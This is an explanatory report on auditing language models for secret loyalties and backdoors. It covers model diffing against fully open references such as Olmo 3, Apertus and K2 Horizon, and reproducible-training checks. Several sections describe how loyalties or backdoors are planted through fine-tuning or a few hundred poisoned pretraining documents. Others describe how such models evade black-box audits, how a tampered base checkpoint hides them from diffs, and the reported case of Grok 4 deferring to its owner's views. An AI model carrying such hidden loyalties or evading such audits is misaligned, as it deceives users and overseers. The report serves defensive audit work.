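# Fully open, reproducible language models as auditors' own reference models

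## Why would an auditor want a reference model the developer did not make?

A language model is a program that predicts text. Given a passage, it computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next, and it writes by choosing one token after another. Its predictions depend on its weights, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts. Its activations are the intermediate numbers it computes while processing a passage, so they change with the passage while the weights stay fixed.

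A language model's training begins with pretraining, a long and expensive stage in which the model learns to predict an enormous body of text, much of it from the web. Fine-tuning continues the training on a much smaller set of examples chosen for a purpose. Post-training, which turns a raw text predictor into an assistant, is a form of fine-tuning. The model that a fine-tune starts from is its base model, and a checkpoint is a copy of the weights at one point in training. A finished chatbot therefore has earlier versions, which its developer usually holds.

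An auditor checks a finished model, the suspect model, for undisclosed behaviour. One way to do this is to compare the suspect model with a reference model, which the auditor presumes to be free of that behaviour, and look at where they differ. For one kind of hidden behaviour, the suspect model's own base model can be the wrong reference, even though it is the obvious choice.

### Secret loyalties

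A secret loyalty is an intentionally implanted, undisclosed disposition to advance the interests of a particular person, company or state, called the principal. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon et al., 2026) gives a hostile state and an executive at an AI company as examples of principals. *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* lists forms of loyalty subtler than open advocacy: a model might work harder on a task when the request seems to come from the principal, or treat the principal's word as more trustworthy than it is.

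A secret loyalty most closely resembles a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as a rare string of characters. In a standard backdoor, the attacker chooses both the trigger and the response in advance. With a full-blown loyalty, as Kwon explains in *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats*, the attacker supplies only a goal and the model works out when and how to serve it, so there is no fixed trigger to look for. But the list of plausible principals is finite, so an auditor can at least test a well-formed question, such as "does this model favour its developer?", even if each test is laborious.

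A deployed chatbot has already shown what such favour might look like. In July 2025 users noticed that Grok 4, made by Elon Musk's company xAI, sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before answering a contentious question. Willison (2025), in *Grok*, asked it for a one-word answer on whom it supported in the conflict between Israel and Palestine. Its visible reasoning included a search of the social network X for Musk's posts on the subject, and it answered "Israel". Yet the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer places ahead of every conversation, did not mention Musk and instructed the model to look for sources representing all sides. When Willison asked whom "one" should support instead of whom "you" support, Grok gave a long comparison of both cases.

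Observers disagree about whether anyone meant this to happen. Willison thought there was a good chance that nobody did. He guessed that the model had learned that xAI built it and that Musk owns xAI, and reasoned from there. The engineer Tim Kellogg was more suspicious. He told the Associated Press, in remarks carried by SFist (2025), that earlier oddities had come from changes to the system prompt, but that this one "seems baked into the core of Grok". xAI's own explanation, published on 15 July, was close to Willison's. The company wrote that when the model is asked what it thinks, it reasons that an AI has no opinions, but that since it is Grok 4 by xAI it should find out what xAI or Musk has said and align itself with the company. xAI added a line to the prompt requiring independent analysis. Two days earlier, according to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's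 views* (2025), it had also promised to fix the underlying model.

If xAI's account is right, Grok 4 had no secret loyalty in the strict sense, because nobody implanted one. *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* treats Grok 4 as a possible accidental case, in which deference to the owner happened to be a good stand-in for what training rewarded. Accidental and intentional loyalties are hard to tell apart from outside. A comparison with other models could have shown how unusual Grok 4's deference to Musk was and whether it favoured him over comparable public figures, but not who, if anyone, intended it.

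### What a comparison buys, and what it assumes

An auditor may not learn much just by questioning a suspect model. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) fine-tuned three sizes of an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download but whose training data are not public. The fine-tuned models encouraged users towards extreme acts that would benefit one politician if the users already held matching extreme views, and otherwise behaved like ordinary assistants. The loyalty appeared in about 70% of new conversations designed to bring it out. They then tried five questioning techniques, from direct interrogation to starting the model's reply with the first words of a confession. When the auditor did not know which politician the model favoured, all five failed every time, even if the auditor knew the circumstances that activate the loyalty.

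The same experiment shows why an audit score needs a baseline. When the auditor knew everything, an automated audit elicited loyal-looking behaviour in 40% of its 20 conversations with the smallest loyal model. The untouched model of that size showed such behaviour at a rate of 70%. Without that comparison, an auditor might take the 40% as proof of loyalty.

Model diffing makes the comparison systematic: it means finding how two models differ by comparing their weights, activations or outputs. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, use outputs alone. They run a fine-tuned model and its base over the same ordinary text and, for each token *v* after each passage *x*, compute

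Δ(*v*, *x*) = ℓ_fine-tuned(*v*, *x*) − ℓ_base(*v*, *x*),

where ℓ is the logit, the raw score that the model turns into a probability. Then they count which tokens most often rank among the largest increases. A model fine-tuned on documents about baking may raise "cake" even in passages that have nothing to do with food. On a model with many deliberately planted biases, a single pass with no particular bias in mind turned up tokens related to roughly a third of them.

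The method works because the subtraction removes what the two models share. Fine-tuning typically uses a small fraction of the computation that pretraining does, so the models share nearly all they have learned, and what remains is short enough to read. Comparing weights can work better still. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, decoded the difference between a backdoored model's weights and its base's into ranked lists of words. Their best method put a word that named the backdoor among the first ten in 11 of 12 test settings.

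Petrowitsch and colleagues explicitly assume that someone inserted the backdoor by fine-tuning an originally benign base model, and that the defender has the weights of both models. If the base model already contained the backdoor, the subtraction can hide it from the auditor.

Suppose an auditor scores models for favouritism on a scale from 0 to 1. A model that treats a principal like any comparable person or company scores 0, and one that takes the principal's side every time scores 1. All the numbers below are invented.

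| Invented case | Suspect | Reference | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loyalty entered in fine-tuning; reference is the developer's base | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Loyalty was already in the base; reference is the developer's base | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Loyalty was already in the base; reference comes from outside | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

In the middle row, the product favours the principal just as strongly as in the other rows, but the comparison shows no difference because the reference model favours the principal equally.

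The suspect's score is *a* + *p*, where *a* is the favouritism it would have picked up innocently from its training text and *p* is the planted part. If the developer's base scores *a* + *q*, where *q* is the planted part already in the base, subtracting the two scores removes *a*, an advantage the auditor may lose with an outside reference. The difference is *p* − *q*, which is zero if the base already had the whole loyalty. If the base had only part of it, say *q* = 0.3 when *p* = 0.5, a difference of 0.2 remains. The planted part therefore cancels completely only if later training neither strengthens nor weakens the loyalty.

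An outside reference has its own innocent level, *b*, so the difference becomes *p* + (*a* − *b*). This includes all of the planted part, *p*, but also *a* − *b*, which has nothing to do with planting. A suspect with nothing planted and *a* = 0.3 would stand 0.2 above a reference with *b* = 0.1 merely because the two developers chose different text. An outside reference therefore removes a blind spot but adds noise, which is an improvement only if someone knows how large the noise usually is.

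The same reasoning applies to weights and activations. Comparing the suspect model with its base hides whatever the two share, whether that is knowledge of grammar and geography or a bias in favor of the developer's chief executive.

### When the developer's base is no use

The simplest reason is that the auditor cannot get the developer's own reference model. A company that sells access to a model over the internet does not need to show anyone an earlier checkpoint, and may regard it as a trade secret. Even an auditor who has the finished weights may lack the base model. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) allows for an auditor with "no access to a trusted base model".

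The loyalty may also have entered during pretraining, in which case every later checkpoint carries it. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, a study of how attackers might tamper with AI models, rank poisoned pretraining data among the main routes of attack, partly because an outsider can plant text on public websites and wait for the developer to collect it. They cite an experiment in which 250 malicious documents were enough to put a backdoor into models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters. But a backdoor is easier to teach than a loyalty. Banerjee and Aarne think it unclear whether an attacker could instil a sophisticated loyalty this way, and Kwon expects that a goal which holds across many situations takes considerably more data. The threat from an outsider with a few hundred web pages therefore remains unproven, but an insider who can edit the pretraining data directly could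 alter far more of it. Developers also increasingly train on text that earlier models wrote, and a compromised model could pass its loyalty to its successors through that text.

In the third case, the person who supplies the base may be the culprit. Banerjee and Aarne single out executives, who can often override security controls, explain away unusual access and put pressure on internal reviews. Junior engineers have less authority but work with the data and weights every day. Insider tampering on behalf of named people is a real risk. Nolan (2025) reported that in February 2025 xAI blamed an employee's unapproved change to Grok's prompt after the chatbot briefly censored answers about Musk and Donald Trump spreading disinformation. A change to the weights is much harder to spot than a change to the prompt, which people can read.

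Even if such a culprit planted the loyalty late, they could fine-tune an old checkpoint until it favoured the principal as much as the product does, then hand it over as the base. The results would then match the second row of the table instead of the first. Banerjee and Aarne recommend cryptographically signed records of each checkpoint, which would make a late substitution difficult. But a signature proves only that nobody has altered the file since the signing, not that the file was clean at the time, and it proves less if the suspect is senior enough to control the signing.

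### Three substitutes

An auditor who cannot use the developer's base model needs a reference from elsewhere. The three main ways to get one require different levels of access to the suspect model.

The easiest option is to use a fully open model, one released with its weights, training data, training code and intermediate checkpoints, such as the Olmo models from the Allen Institute for AI. An open-weight model could also serve as the reference, but the auditor would then be trusting a second developer's undisclosed data. Publication does not guarantee a clean model, but it lets people check. To compare favouritism scores, the auditor needs only the suspect model's answers. Output probabilities allow a finer comparison, although Diff Mining in its present form requires both models to split text into the same tokens, which unrelated models often do not. With the suspect model's weights, the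 auditor can also compare activations. Until recently researchers did this almost entirely between a base model and its own fine-tune, but *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) extends it to models with different architectures. The auditor cannot subtract one set of weights from the other here, because that requires a shared architecture and, in practice, a shared ancestor.

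A replica takes more effort, because the auditor trains a model from scratch to approximate the suspect without the behaviour in question. The auditor therefore decides what goes into the training data and who can access them. The test itself again requires only the suspect's answers. If the auditor also knows how the suspect divides text into tokens, the replica can do the same, which makes their output probabilities straightforward to compare. With the suspect's weights, the auditor could also copy its architecture, but would still not know the data, their order, or the code and settings used to train the suspect.

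The auditor can also start from a public model and make it more like the suspect. Haselhorst and colleagues call the public model an anchor. They fine-tune it to reproduce the suspect's activations on ordinary prompts, expecting it to copy the suspect's everyday workings but not anything that ordinary prompts never trigger. This method requires the most access to the suspect, because the auditor needs its internal activations. In practice, the auditor must have the suspect's weights or persuade the developer to run the computation.

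Access matters at least as much as the choice of reference, and a better reference does not help if the test never provokes the behaviour. Lamerton and Roger had the ideal reference, the models from which they had built their loyal ones, but comparing answers alone did not distinguish the two until the auditor knew the principal.

Three obstacles stand in the way of this. The first is the cost of the computing and expert labour needed to train or adapt a reference. The second is scale, because the models an outsider can obtain or afford are smaller than the largest commercial ones. The third is fidelity, or how closely an outsider can match a recipe that the developer keeps secret. Every mismatch contributes to the term *a* − *b*.

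## Which models are published completely enough to serve?

A published model is the cheapest of the three substitutes because someone else has already paid to train it. Its weights alone are enough for comparing answers. The auditor can use the rest of the release to check that the model is clean and to help explain any differences.

Suppose a suspect model praises a certain chief executive more than the reference does. With the reference's training data, the auditor can check how often that person appears in it and how they are portrayed. If they hardly appear, the reference's weaker praise reflects a lack of data, and the comparison means little. Without the training data, nobody can tell how much of the gap is the innocent difference, *a* − *b*.

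"The data" has to mean the text that the model was trained on. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), the technical report on a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), distinguishes a data pool from a data mix. The pool is all the cleaned text available to the developer, and the mix is the tokens used in training, which may repeat some documents and omit others. Ai2 published both for Olmo 3's pretraining, where the pool holds 9 trillion tokens and the mix about 6 trillion. An auditor who searched only the pool could find a suspicious document that the model was never trained on, or miss that it was trained on another one repeatedly.

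An auditor who wants to rerun part of the training most needs the data order, the code and the settings, since the same text in a different order produces different weights. With intermediate checkpoints, the auditor can start partway through training, leave out a batch of doubtful documents and see whether a preference still develops. The checkpoints also show roughly when the preference first appeared. The logs record how well the model was predicting text at each step, so the auditor can compare a rerun with the original.

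The model being audited is usually a finished assistant, so the auditor needs a reference model that is also an assistant. A raw text predictor may answer a question with more questions, which would make its favouritism score hard to interpret. Because a preference can also enter during post-training, the reference model's post-training data should be as public as its pretraining data.

### Degrees of openness

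Few releases contain all of this, and developers define full openness differently. Ai2's model announcement, *Olmo 3*, describes fully open models as those whose training data, code and weights are all public. The LLM360 project, which shares origins with the K2 models discussed below, also asks for training logs and checkpoints from every stage. An auditor should prefer LLM360's stricter standard. Open-weight models fall well short of both standards, and some omit weights an auditor would want. Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B, for instance, has no public base model, according to Ettinger and colleagues.

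Publishing the code does not make up for missing data. Shravan (2026), in *Reversible Foundations*, describes LightningLM, a model with about 120 billion parameters (weights) that he trained on a single machine with eight processors. He lists as public the models, the training code and the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, but not the training text. A scoring program helped choose that text during training, so an outsider with the code would still not know which text was used. He also grew each larger model from the weights of a smaller one, so anything planted in the first could have passed to the rest. He marks which of his claims rest on public files and which rest on session records that he did not keep. This helps an engineer who wants to copy the method, but an auditor still cannot establish whether the model is a clean reference.

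A release can also be only partly open because it builds on another developer's model. The chipmaker NVIDIA built its Llama Nemotron on Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model. Meta's pretraining data remain private, however much NVIDIA publishes about its own additions.

### The candidates

Publishing a model's whole training history for research goes back to Pythia, a 2023 suite led by the research group EleutherAI. Its models come in several sizes, share one training recipe and include intermediate checkpoints. Researchers have used them to study how models memorise text and acquire abilities. Pythia is now too weak to stand in for a modern chatbot. According to Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro*, Pythia's largest model scores around chance on MMLU, a standard multiple-choice exam, and can process only 2,048 tokens at a time.

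Four newer families are more plausible. The token counts below cover pretraining only, B stands for billion and T for trillion.

| Family | Released | Sizes | Pretraining tokens | What is public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 and 3.1 | November and December 2025 | 7B, 32B | Up to 5.9T | Weights, exact data for every stage, checkpoints, code, logs |
| Apertus 1.5 | July 2026 | 8B, 70B | 15T, then 2T more (70B) | Weights and data, with pipelines and checkpoints promised at launch; Apache 2.0 plus a usage policy |
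| K2 Horizon | September 2026 | Six, from 0.9B to 375B | 5T (0.9B), 15.1T (375B), 22T (the other four) | Weights, pretraining data, 380 checkpoints, code, logs; Apache 2.0, with web data under CC BY 4.0 |
| Olmicro | November 2026 | Five, from 275M to 2.7B | 0.4T to 5.1T | Weights, data, 1,707 checkpoints, code, logs |

Olmo 3 is the most completely published of the four. Ai2 released a separate dataset for each step of post-training: example answers to imitate, pairs of better and worse answers, and problems the model was rewarded for solving. An auditor who finds a preference in the finished assistant can test the model as it was before each step to find where the preference appeared, then read the data for that step. The family includes both reasoning models, which write out their thinking before answering, and ordinary chat models, so the auditor can choose the kind that matches the suspect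 model.

In the December update, Ai2 made Olmo 3.1 Think 32B by resuming the reward-based training of the earlier 32B reasoning model for 21 more days on the same dataset. Auditors can therefore compare the two models to see how far a favouritism score can move from longer training alone.

Olmicro has far more checkpoints, but all five of its models are raw text predictors. An auditor would have to post-train one before comparing it with a chatbot, and the largest has only about a twelfth as many parameters as the larger Olmo 3 model. Olmicro is better suited to experiments on how preferences form than to direct comparison with a commercial product.

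Apertus comes from the Swiss AI Initiative, a project of the universities ETH Zurich and EPFL and the Swiss national supercomputing centre. The initiative trained the original 70B model from scratch on 15 trillion tokens, according to its model card, *Apertus-70B-2509*, and then made version 1.5 by continuing the training for another 2 trillion. Anyone checking where version 1.5 came from must therefore check both runs. When version 1.5 launched, Public AI, which hosts the model, promised in *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland* to release the training pipelines and intermediate checkpoints "in the coming weeks".

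Marin, from Stanford, also meets Ai2's definition of a fully open model. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra, with 550 billion parameters, may not. *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026) classifies it as an open-weight model, but the K2 Team competes with NVIDIA and has an interest in not counting it as fully open. An auditor who wants a model of that size should first check what data NVIDIA has released for each training stage.

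Licences matter because an auditor has to modify a reference model and may need to hand it to a regulator or a court. Apache 2.0 permits both, and CC BY 4.0 allows the reuse of data with credit. The page for the smaller Apertus 1.5 model, Swiss AI Initiative's *Apertus v1.5 8B*, also requires users to accept a usage policy and share their email address with the makers before downloading it, which makes a discreet audit harder.

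### K2 Horizon, promised and delivered

K2 Horizon is by far the largest candidate, and its release shows how a developer can announce more than it has published. The Institute of Foundation Models (IFM), part of the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) in Abu Dhabi, made the model. On 3 September 2026, MBZUAI (2026) announced that every model in the family was fully open, "with weights, code, training data, and methodology".

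The next day, Cornelißen (2026) tried the links and reported the results in *K2 Horizon*, an article for the German site KIberblick. The server refused access to the pretraining and mid-training datasets, and neither appeared in IFM's list of public datasets. IFM's documentation was also inconsistent. IFM described the data, code and intermediate checkpoints as already public on the card for a version of the 7B model, *K2-Horizon-7B-GGUF*, but wrote on the flagship's card, *K2-Horizon-375B-A23B-FP8*, that they "will be released". Cornelißen saw this as a promise not yet fulfilled rather than fraud, and advised anyone who wanted the models for their reproducibility to check for themselves.

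By November much of the gap had closed. *K2-Horizon* lists 380 checkpoints across the six models, logs from 58 training runs, 17 code repositories and 21.6 terabytes of pretraining data in five collections. The web collection suits an audit well because the sample records on its card, *TxT360 v2*, give each page's address and the date a crawler copied it. An auditor who finds a flattering article about a possible principal can therefore see which site it came from. But the card describes the contents as sources that users can combine in their own proportions, so they are closer to a pool than a mix. The technical report also treats multilingual text and existing public datasets separately from the five collections, so an auditor may have to get those elsewhere.

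The larger gap comes after pretraining. The flagship's mid-training, a second stage on more carefully chosen text, used about 1.9 trillion tokens, and the final round of imitation training for the assistant used another 330 billion. IFM published the programs that produced the data for these stages and, in the technical report, directs readers to regenerate the data with them. At launch, IFM said it would supply recipes in place of some data, and a recipe may be all it can offer where it lacks the right to redistribute a text.

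For an auditor, a recipe is a poor substitute for the dataset itself. Much of this material is synthetic, meaning that language models wrote it, and a model usually produces different text each time it is given the same prompt. The auditor could generate a similar dataset but could not search the text K2 Horizon was trained on. If someone had slipped a few thousand loyal examples into the original, the regenerated copy would not contain them.

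An auditor could work around part of this problem by post-training IFM's end-of-pretraining checkpoint on Ai2's published datasets. IFM labels that checkpoint, and most of the data up to that point are public. The auditor would give up the polish of IFM's own assistant, but anyone could read the data used in the later stages. Nobody has tested such a hybrid, so the auditor would first have to measure its ordinary behaviour.

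IFM trained four of the K2 Horizon models, from 3.7B to 36B parameters, on the same 22 trillion tokens with the same recipe, and two pairs of them on identical batches of data. If two of these models treat a person or company differently, the choice of pretraining text cannot be the reason.

### What an openness score measures

An auditor can start with the European Open Source AI Index, a public database supported by the Dutch Research Council. Its editors score releases on availability, documentation and access. Availability covers training code, as well as data and weights, which the editors assess separately for the base model and the finished assistant. Documentation covers the code, the hardware, scientific papers and standard descriptions of the model and its data. Access includes licensing, where the editors set a strict test by asking whether approved open-source licences cover the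 whole project, "including all data sources and training pipeline code".

Auditors need separate scores for the base model and the assistant because these expose releases like Llama Nemotron, in which one developer builds on a model that another trained on undisclosed data. However, the criteria omit intermediate checkpoints, data order and training logs, while including a peer-reviewed paper and a convenient software package, neither of which makes a model a cleaner reference. A model could therefore get a high total even if nobody can retrace its training, so the entries for individual criteria are a better guide.

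The entries also lag behind model releases. On 27 August 2026 the index listed the original Apertus 70B, a month after its successor came out, and K2-V2, the 70B model that IFM released in December 2025. Inclusion alone doesn't show that a model is published completely, since the database also covers open-weight models such as xAI's Grok 2.

### Will there be a next one?

An auditor who has downloaded a reference model and its data can keep using them even if the developer withdraws them. Storage is manageable, as K2 Horizon's flagship weights occupy 758 gigabytes. But a reference model becomes outdated, because its data doesn't cover people who became prominent or companies that formed after its developer collected it. The model therefore cannot show how a clean model would treat them. The dates in K2 Horizon's web sample, for example, run from 2017 to July 2024. Auditors of new commercial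 models will need new reference models, and only a few institutions make them.

In June 2026 a dispute arose over whether Ai2 would stop training Olmo models from scratch. On 30 November Ai2 wrote that its commitment to making AI research broadly accessible "remains unchanged", and began a week of four open releases with Olmicro. Ai2 pretrained all five Olmicro models itself, so it has not abandoned training from scratch. But the largest Olmicro model has only 2.7 billion parameters, compared with 32 billion for the largest Olmo, and Ai2's statement did not promise another large model. An auditor should not plan around a bigger Olmo until Ai2 announces one.

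The other suppliers appear steadier. When the Swiss partners launched Apertus 1.5, CSCS (2026), the supercomputing centre among them, described plans for regular updates over the coming years as part of a public alternative to commercial AI. IFM released the 375B K2 Horizon nine months after the 70B K2-V2. Companies also contribute. Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#23)*, a survey of that summer's releases, note that the chipmaker AMD published checkpoints from each stage of its 16B Instella-MoE. But each project depends on a sponsor who could change plans, so an auditor who expects to work for years would do well to keep complete copies from more than one of them, including the data and code, while they are still available.

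## Can a published training run be repeated and checked?

Published data help an auditor only if the model was trained on them. A developer could release a harmless dataset to hide what it really used, or name the wrong dataset by mistake. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports strong evidence of such a mistake in the Pythia model pythia-2.8b-deduped. Its documentation lists a dataset with duplicate documents removed, but the model was apparently trained on the version that still had them. The direct way to catch either problem is to repeat the training and check whether it produces the same weights.

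There are three standards for judging whether a repeated training run produced the same model. The strictest is that the weights match bit for bit. A looser one is that they match within a small tolerance. The loosest is only that the two models behave alike, for instance by predicting ordinary text equally well. This last standard is nearly useless in an audit, because a model with a backdoor would meet it too. The auditor needs one of the other two, and an exact match is hard to get.

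### Why the same recipe gives different weights

Computers store weights as floating-point numbers, which keep only a fixed number of significant digits. In single precision, a common 32-bit format, the numbers that a computer can represent near 100 million lie 8 apart. Adding 1 to 100,000,000 therefore rounds straight back to 100,000,000, and the order of a sum changes its result:

(100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 = 0

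1 + (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) = 1

Rounding errors in training are usually far smaller than this. But each training step involves an enormous number of additions and starts from the weights the previous step produced, so small early differences can grow.

The order varies because models train on graphics processors (GPUs), which split a long sum among thousands of parallel threads. Qiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) explain in *DASH* that in the usual fast method for attention, the part of a language model that relates tokens to one another, each section of the chip adds its share to the total as soon as it finishes. The order therefore depends on which section finishes first, and two runs on the same machine can differ. In *Error Diffusion Replaces Latent Weights* (2026), a study of models with very compact weights, the author fixed the seed and documented the order in which the program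 used random numbers. Reruns of one configuration still differed in prediction error, the quantity that training reduces, by up to about 0.02 nats.

Most training software has a deterministic mode, which gives the same result every time on the same machine. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, distinguish this from reproducibility, which they define as getting the same result on different hardware. Another GPU may split a sum differently, which can change the rounding. Software for one chip may compute *a* × *b* + *c* as a single instruction that rounds once, and software for another as two instructions that round twice. Different chips also turn the same seed into different random numbers. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, trained on three types of NVIDIA GPU with the same software version, seed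 and deterministic settings, and the results still diverged. They note that such models can have similar overall accuracy but make very different predictions.

A long run is also harder to repeat because the number of GPUs can change partway through, and in conventional training programs the order of the data depends on that number. According to Ettinger and colleagues, the main pretraining of the 32B Olmo 3 model took about 9.5 days on 512 GPUs and then 35 days on 1,024, including restarts after crashes. To repeat that run exactly, an auditor would have to know when each change happened and how it affected the order of the data.

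Engineers can remove all of these practical obstacles. Running a finished model is simpler than training one, and *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) reports identical results for running one once the experimenters had fixed the GPU model, the software versions, the number format and how the work was divided among chips.

### Rerunning one segment

Checkpoints let an auditor check a training run in pieces, by rerunning only the segment between two neighbouring checkpoints. AI2's *OLMo*, the code repository for the previous Olmo generation, provides a checkpoint at least every 1,000 steps, where a step is one update of the weights after one batch of text.

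1. Download the checkpoints at both ends of the segment. The first must include the optimizer's state, the running averages that help set the size of each update. For the common optimizer Adam, this takes up twice as much space as the weights, as Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025) note in *Verde*.
2. Reconstruct the batches that the developer used between the two checkpoints, in order.
3. Install the same code and software versions, and use the same type and number of GPUs if possible.
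4. Load the first checkpoint and train up to the step at which the developer saved the second.
5. Measure how far the new weights are from the published ones.

If both sides used fully reproducible software, step 5 is a yes-or-no comparison. Otherwise the auditor needs a tolerance. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, divide the gap between the two results by the distance that the weights travelled during the segment:

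error = ‖*R* − *E*‖ ÷ ½(‖*R* − *S*‖ + ‖*E* − *S*‖),

where *S* and *E* are the published weights at the start and end, *R* is the result of the rerun, and ‖ ‖ is ordinary straight-line distance with each weight as one coordinate. Suppose that both the original and the rerun moved the weights by 10 units. If they finished 0.2 units apart, the error is 0.02, and if they finished 4 units apart, it is 0.4.

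The auditor can choose the cut-off by rerunning an honest segment several times and seeing how much the results vary. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) describes the usual rule, which is that the cut-off should be above the error from low-level hardware noise but far below the distance between runs that differ in their other sources of randomness.

A check that tolerates small differences between the original run and the rerun can miss small changes to the training data. Choi and colleagues trained GPT-2, an old model with 124 million parameters, and simulated a developer who secretly added computer code to one segment of the data. The code made up 5% of the segment's roughly 490 million tokens, or about 25 million, and rerunning the segment exposed it. A backdoor can require much less data. In an experiment that Banerjee and Aarne cite, 250 malicious documents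 were enough. If each were 1,000 tokens long, they would total only 250,000 tokens. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot detect backdoors inserted through such small additions. An exact comparison could expose even one extra document if the auditor reran the segment containing it.

### How many segments to rerun

Suppose that a training run has 150 segments and the auditor can afford to rerun 15, chosen at random. If the developer altered one segment, the auditor misses it with probability 135/150, or 90%. If the developer altered ten, the chance that all ten escape is

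135/150 × 134/149 × … × 126/141 ≈ 0.34.

The auditor misses all ten altered segments about 34% of the time, even with a perfect test for each segment. The auditor would have to rerun 38 segments for a 95% chance of catching at least one of the ten. If only one segment were altered, the same chance would require rerunning 143, almost the whole run.

Rerunning random segments is therefore a reasonable way to catch a developer who misdescribed much of the training, but a poor way to catch someone who added a few documents to one batch. The auditor can improve the odds by choosing some segments deliberately. In the GPT-2 experiments, the weights moved unusually far during the segments with added data, so segments with unusually large weight changes are worth rerunning. The last segment is also worth rerunning, because someone who tampered with the weights at the end would leave every earlier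 segment intact. The auditor should also confirm that the final checkpoint and the released model are the same file.

Developers sometimes run parts of training in parallel and merge the results. Ai2 did this in the second stage of training Olmo 3's 32B model, with two runs of 100 billion tokens each. Someone checking that stage has to cover both runs and repeat the merge.

### From proof-of-learning to exact replay

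Researchers first studied these checks for other reasons, such as settling who owns a model or confirming that a hired computing company had done its work. *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (2020) has the trainer record hashes of the data and checkpoints. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file that changes if anything in the file does. The checker can then choose which parts to rerun, and the trainer cannot swap the files without being detected. In *Proof-of-Learning*, Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021) developed the idea into a protocol in which the trainer logs checkpoints and batches and the checker reruns a selection. They argued that forging such a log would take at least as much work as real training. Later researchers found ways to forge one, partly by exploiting the small mismatches that the checker must allow because of hardware noise.

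Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud responded in 2023 with proof-of-training-data, which has to withstand a forger with more computing power than the original run used. One of their two main additions requires the trainer to derive the seed from a hash of the whole dataset, so changing a single bit of the data changes the starting weights and the data order. A forger then cannot adjust the data afterwards to reach a chosen result. The other is a quick test of memorisation. A model predicts a passage unusually well just after training on it, so the checker can test whether each checkpoint does this for the text it was supposedly just trained on. Testing 1% of the data adds about 1.3% to the computation needed for training.

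The memorisation test catches invented checkpoints and missing data, but not undisclosed data, because the checker can only test for passages that have been disclosed. That is a serious gap for anyone looking for a secret loyalty, since the forger is trying to hide extra text. The seed rule also has to be in place before training starts, so an auditor cannot apply it to an existing model.

Srivastava, Arora and Boneh tried to remove the need for a tolerance. In their method, the trainer computes in higher precision than the final weights need and rounds at regular points. Rounding removes most hardware differences, but occasionally two GPUs produce values on opposite sides of a rounding boundary, so one rounds up and the other rounds down. The trainer therefore records the direction of roundings near a boundary, and the auditor copies them. This gave exactly the same weights on three types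 of GPU, for GPT-2 and for an image model with 23 million parameters. If an auditor repeats the whole run and gets a different result, they can find the first step where the two runs disagree by searching the hashes, halving the range each time. With 150 checkpoints, this takes at most eight comparisons. The weakness, again, is that the trainer has to keep the rounding log during the original run.

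Arun and colleagues wrote software that performs every addition in the same order on any supported GPU. The software made training a small Llama model about 60% slower. When two trainers disagree, their protocol narrows the dispute to a single mathematical operation, which a referee with little computing power can recompute. A cryptographic proof of the whole computation would be stronger, but they estimate that producing one takes at least 10,000 times as much work as the computation itself. For a model with 125 million parameters, proving one training step takes about 15 minutes.

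*TAO* (Zhang, 2025) sets a separate tolerance for each mathematical operation instead of one for the final result. The tolerances measured in practice were 100 to 1,000 times tighter than the theoretical worst case, and every attack designed to stay within them failed. The tests covered the outputs of neural networks on untrusted hardware, so they do not establish that the method would catch a few poisoned documents in a long training run.

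Large developers now have their own reason to make training deterministic, which is that it helps them find faults. Qiang and colleagues, some of whom work at ByteDance, call it an increasingly standard practice in industry. The deterministic version of a common attention method can slow one part of training by up to 37.9%, and Qiang and colleagues' scheduling method makes that part up to 1.28 times as fast. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a Chinese open-weight model, describes deterministic software for pretraining, post-training and everyday use, with minimal loss of speed. Outsiders still cannot repeat DeepSeek's training because they do not have its data.

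Post-training is harder to repeat than pretraining. In reward-based training, the model writes answers and then learns from them, so one different token can change all the data that follow. Choi and colleagues excluded this kind of training from their protocol because nobody knows the data in advance. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) describes how engineers found that a model's answers can vary with the number of requests a machine handles at once, and wrote software to prevent it. The first version reduced speed by about 61.5% and a later one by about 34%. The engineers behind the later version then made reward-based training fully reproducible.

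### A run that anyone can replay

The most complete attempt so far is Open-1B, which Donaghy and colleagues at the company Gensyn released in September 2026. It is a base model with 1.6 billion parameters, trained on 400 billion tokens, and it comes with its full pretraining dataset, a checkpoint every 100 steps and a hash for every step. To make the run repeatable, Gensyn fixed the order of every addition and used one rounding convention for all hardware. Each random number depends only on the seed and its position in the sequence, and the order of the data stays the same however many GPUs are used.

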